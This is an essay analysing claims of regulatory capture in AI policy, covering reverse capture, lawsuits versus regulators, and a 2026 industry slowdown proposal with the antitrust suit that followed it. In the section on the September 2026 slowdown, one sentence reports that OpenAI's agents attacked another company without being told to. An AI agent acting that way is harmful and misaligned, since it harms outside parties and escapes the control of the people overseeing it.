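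Aviation doesn't support the claim that every regulator fails. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes, and Congress began removing those powers in 1978 and later closed it. The FAA, a separate agency, regulates safety and has sometimes been too close to the industry. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But US airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash before January 2025, and regulation is one reason for that record, though not the only one.

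If legislators accept the futility argument and pass nothing because officials might later weaken the law, companies that hoped to avoid regulation get what they want without having to influence any officials.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar reply to Tabarrok. He thinks that regulation often goes wrong, but that a world without it would be even more dangerous. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who expect disaster should be especially careful not to make things worse. He fears that very strong controls could lead to totalitarianism, or that governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. These fears apply much more to powers to control AI development than to duties to publish information, so they are a reason to choose carefully among rules.

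Some rules leave companies less room to influence officials. Kokotajlo would make developers tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe. An official who wanted to favour a company couldn't easily hide a weak safety argument that everyone had read. He also thinks a complete pause would be harder to capture than a complicated set of tests, because officials would have fewer details to negotiate. But a complete pause would stop harmless work too. Kokotajlo was particularly worried about a selective pause that spared the biggest companies.

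Placing evaluators inside the companies is more open to capture. Amodei models this on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Kwak's research on cultural capture suggests that supervisors in that position may come to share the bankers' outlook. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner for the New York Federal Reserve, released secret recordings that suggested some of her colleagues were reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), Anthropic offers its evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish what they find. The right to publish should help, but moving evaluators between companies and having someone other than the companies choose and pay them would help more.

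### Reverse regulatory capture

Industry can also use an accusation of capture to defeat a rule, a tactic that some writers on AI safety call "reverse regulatory capture". A lobbyist who wants less regulation can win support from people who distrust big companies by saying that those companies want more of it.

The super PAC Leading the Future is the best evidence that this happens in AI. OpenAI's president helped pay for the group's attacks on the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which he would have had little business reason to do if the law protected incumbents from start-ups.

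Some accusations of capture barely discuss the rule. In June 2026 two former White House advisers, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, asked Congress to require independent audits of developers' safety claims. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called this disguised regulatory capture by Anthropic and said the sentence about audits was "the whole game". Ball does not support every safety rule, since he had opposed SB 1047. More importantly, whether audits would hurt start-ups depends on which developers must have them, and Illinois has shown that a state can require them of large developers alone.

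In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied, the most common justifications for weakening rules were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest requires less of it. The capture argument may therefore not be the usual excuse.

An accusation of reverse capture has the same weakness as an accusation of capture, because a speaker's financial interest doesn't make a claim false. Andreessen's firm would profit from weaker regulation, but it also knows a good deal about what start-ups can afford. Start-ups build products on models that larger companies publish, so a law that discouraged publication could hurt start-ups even if it exempted them. It makes sense to be equally suspicious of companies that ask for rules and companies that fight them, and then to judge the rule on its merits.

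Many people who complain about capture still want stricter regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. One way to tell such critics from people who simply oppose a rule is to see how they respond when legislators fix the problem they complained about. Someone worried about start-ups should object less once a bill exempts them, or explain what harm remains.

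### Whether courts are harder to capture

The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies want a special regulator because new regulators are easier to control than old ones. To guard against capture, she would rely more on negligence and product-liability lawsuits, state attorneys general and rewards for whistleblowers. If companies captured the federal government, the other enforcers could still act.

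Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has also argued for lawsuits. He reasons that lobbyists can dilute a law while legislators are writing it, but a company in court can only try not to lose.

This argument has some merit. A judge hears both sides in public, gives reasons and usually moves on to a case about something else, whereas a specialist regulator meets the same companies every month. People can also sue when no agency is willing to act. Matthew Butterick, a writer and lawyer, reports in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that he found his own works in training datasets in 2022 and started the first lawsuits over them.

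But companies can influence what courts decide over time. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out that organisations which are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones they expect to win, so the published decisions favour them. A badly prepared lawsuit can also do lasting damage, because a company that wins can cite the decision against the next person who sues. One of Ellen's critics made this point about the Federal Trade Commission's failed cases against technology companies.

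Legislatures can also block lawsuits. After American cities sued gun manufacturers over shootings, Congress barred most such suits in 2005. Teachout's own example of this is Section 230. Lawsuits therefore don't remove the need to win in the legislature. Companies that fear losing in court have more reason to lobby for immunity, as OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill showed.

Teachout also expects liability to work through investors. She argues that if a company has to disclose that its product might destroy civilisation, investors won't buy its shares, so it won't build the product. But Amodei has warned publicly about catastrophe for years, and investors have still valued Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars. They may think a disaster is unlikely, or realise that they can lose no more than they invested.

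Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want the new expert agency that Teachout distrusts. In their view, the United States has applied old laws to technology companies that those laws were never meant for, much as programmers accumulate "technical debt" by patching bad code instead of rewriting it. Ramakrishnan recommends using both an agency and the courts, which would limit the damage if companies captured either one. Teachout accepts that expert agencies can help if other people can also enforce the law, so the dispute is partly about whether to establish the agency or that wider enforcement first.

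### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

The capture argument had a prominent new case in the autumn of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the slowdown to begin. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer without being told to.

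Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside every leading company and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" so that companies could hold their discussions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

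Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably.

Politicians from the president's party did not. Trump asked why executives would want regulation that could bankrupt them, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to talk. The administration's two complaints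 are hard to reconcile, because a rule that bankrupts the leading companies can't also be a moat that protects them.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies broke the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

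According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite a statement by Chris Lehane of OpenAI that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and they present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law.

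American law separates lobbying from collusion much as the plaintiffs do. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled against truckers who had sued a group of railways for campaigning together for laws against trucking. Companies may therefore jointly ask for a law that would hurt their rivals, but a private agreement with the same effect can be illegal, even if it is well intended. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

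The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Promising to admit evaluators does not by itself slow development, and a company can copy a competitor's announcement without making a deal. But the law is uncertain, which makes the request for a waiver less suspicious than it looks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request by Anthropic for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law lets the companies cooperate more than the debate suggests. If he is right, they may need the guidance more than the waiver.

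Whether a slowdown would protect Anthropic depends on whom it covers. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a challenger, and a rule halves the speed of the leading company only. The challenger catches up in a year and Anthropic loses its lead, but the rule then applies to the challenger too, which makes it much harder to overtake Anthropic. A slowdown could also save the leaders money. Suppose four companies each spend $40 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with one another. If all of them cut that to $30 billion, each saves $10 billion a year without losing customers to the others.

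Observers have read the same events in at least four ways.

| Reading | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier to entry | The company in the lead proposed the slowdown | Anthropic's version would not slow companies that are catching up |
| A cartel | Rivals agreed within days, and all could save money | They did it in public, and Amodei asked for legal permission |
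| An escape from liability | Companies have sought immunity and federal preemption | A waiver for safety talks would not stop injured people suing, and Anthropic opposed immunity in Illinois |
| An escape from a dangerous race | Each company fears losing customers if it slows down alone | OpenAI and Google had just opposed more frequent outside testing in Massachusetts |

Erickson's column favours the cartel reading. Dayen and Stoller (2026), in *Organized Money*, think the companies are really worried about liability. They point to Colorado, where technology companies lobbied against liability when legislators replaced the state's AI law. Teachout connects the two readings by arguing that companies that cooperate can resist pressure from lawsuits. For example, if all the leading developers adopt the same tests, each can cite the others as evidence that it took reasonable care. A court wouldn't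 have to accept that defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

The race explains Anthropic's conduct better than the other explanations, though the company may also want profit. It explains OpenAI's and Google's conduct less well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives a good reason not to let the companies' motives decide the policy. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so somebody else should set the pace.

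On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could be content with that. But in November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He was asking for much more than the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress the month before.
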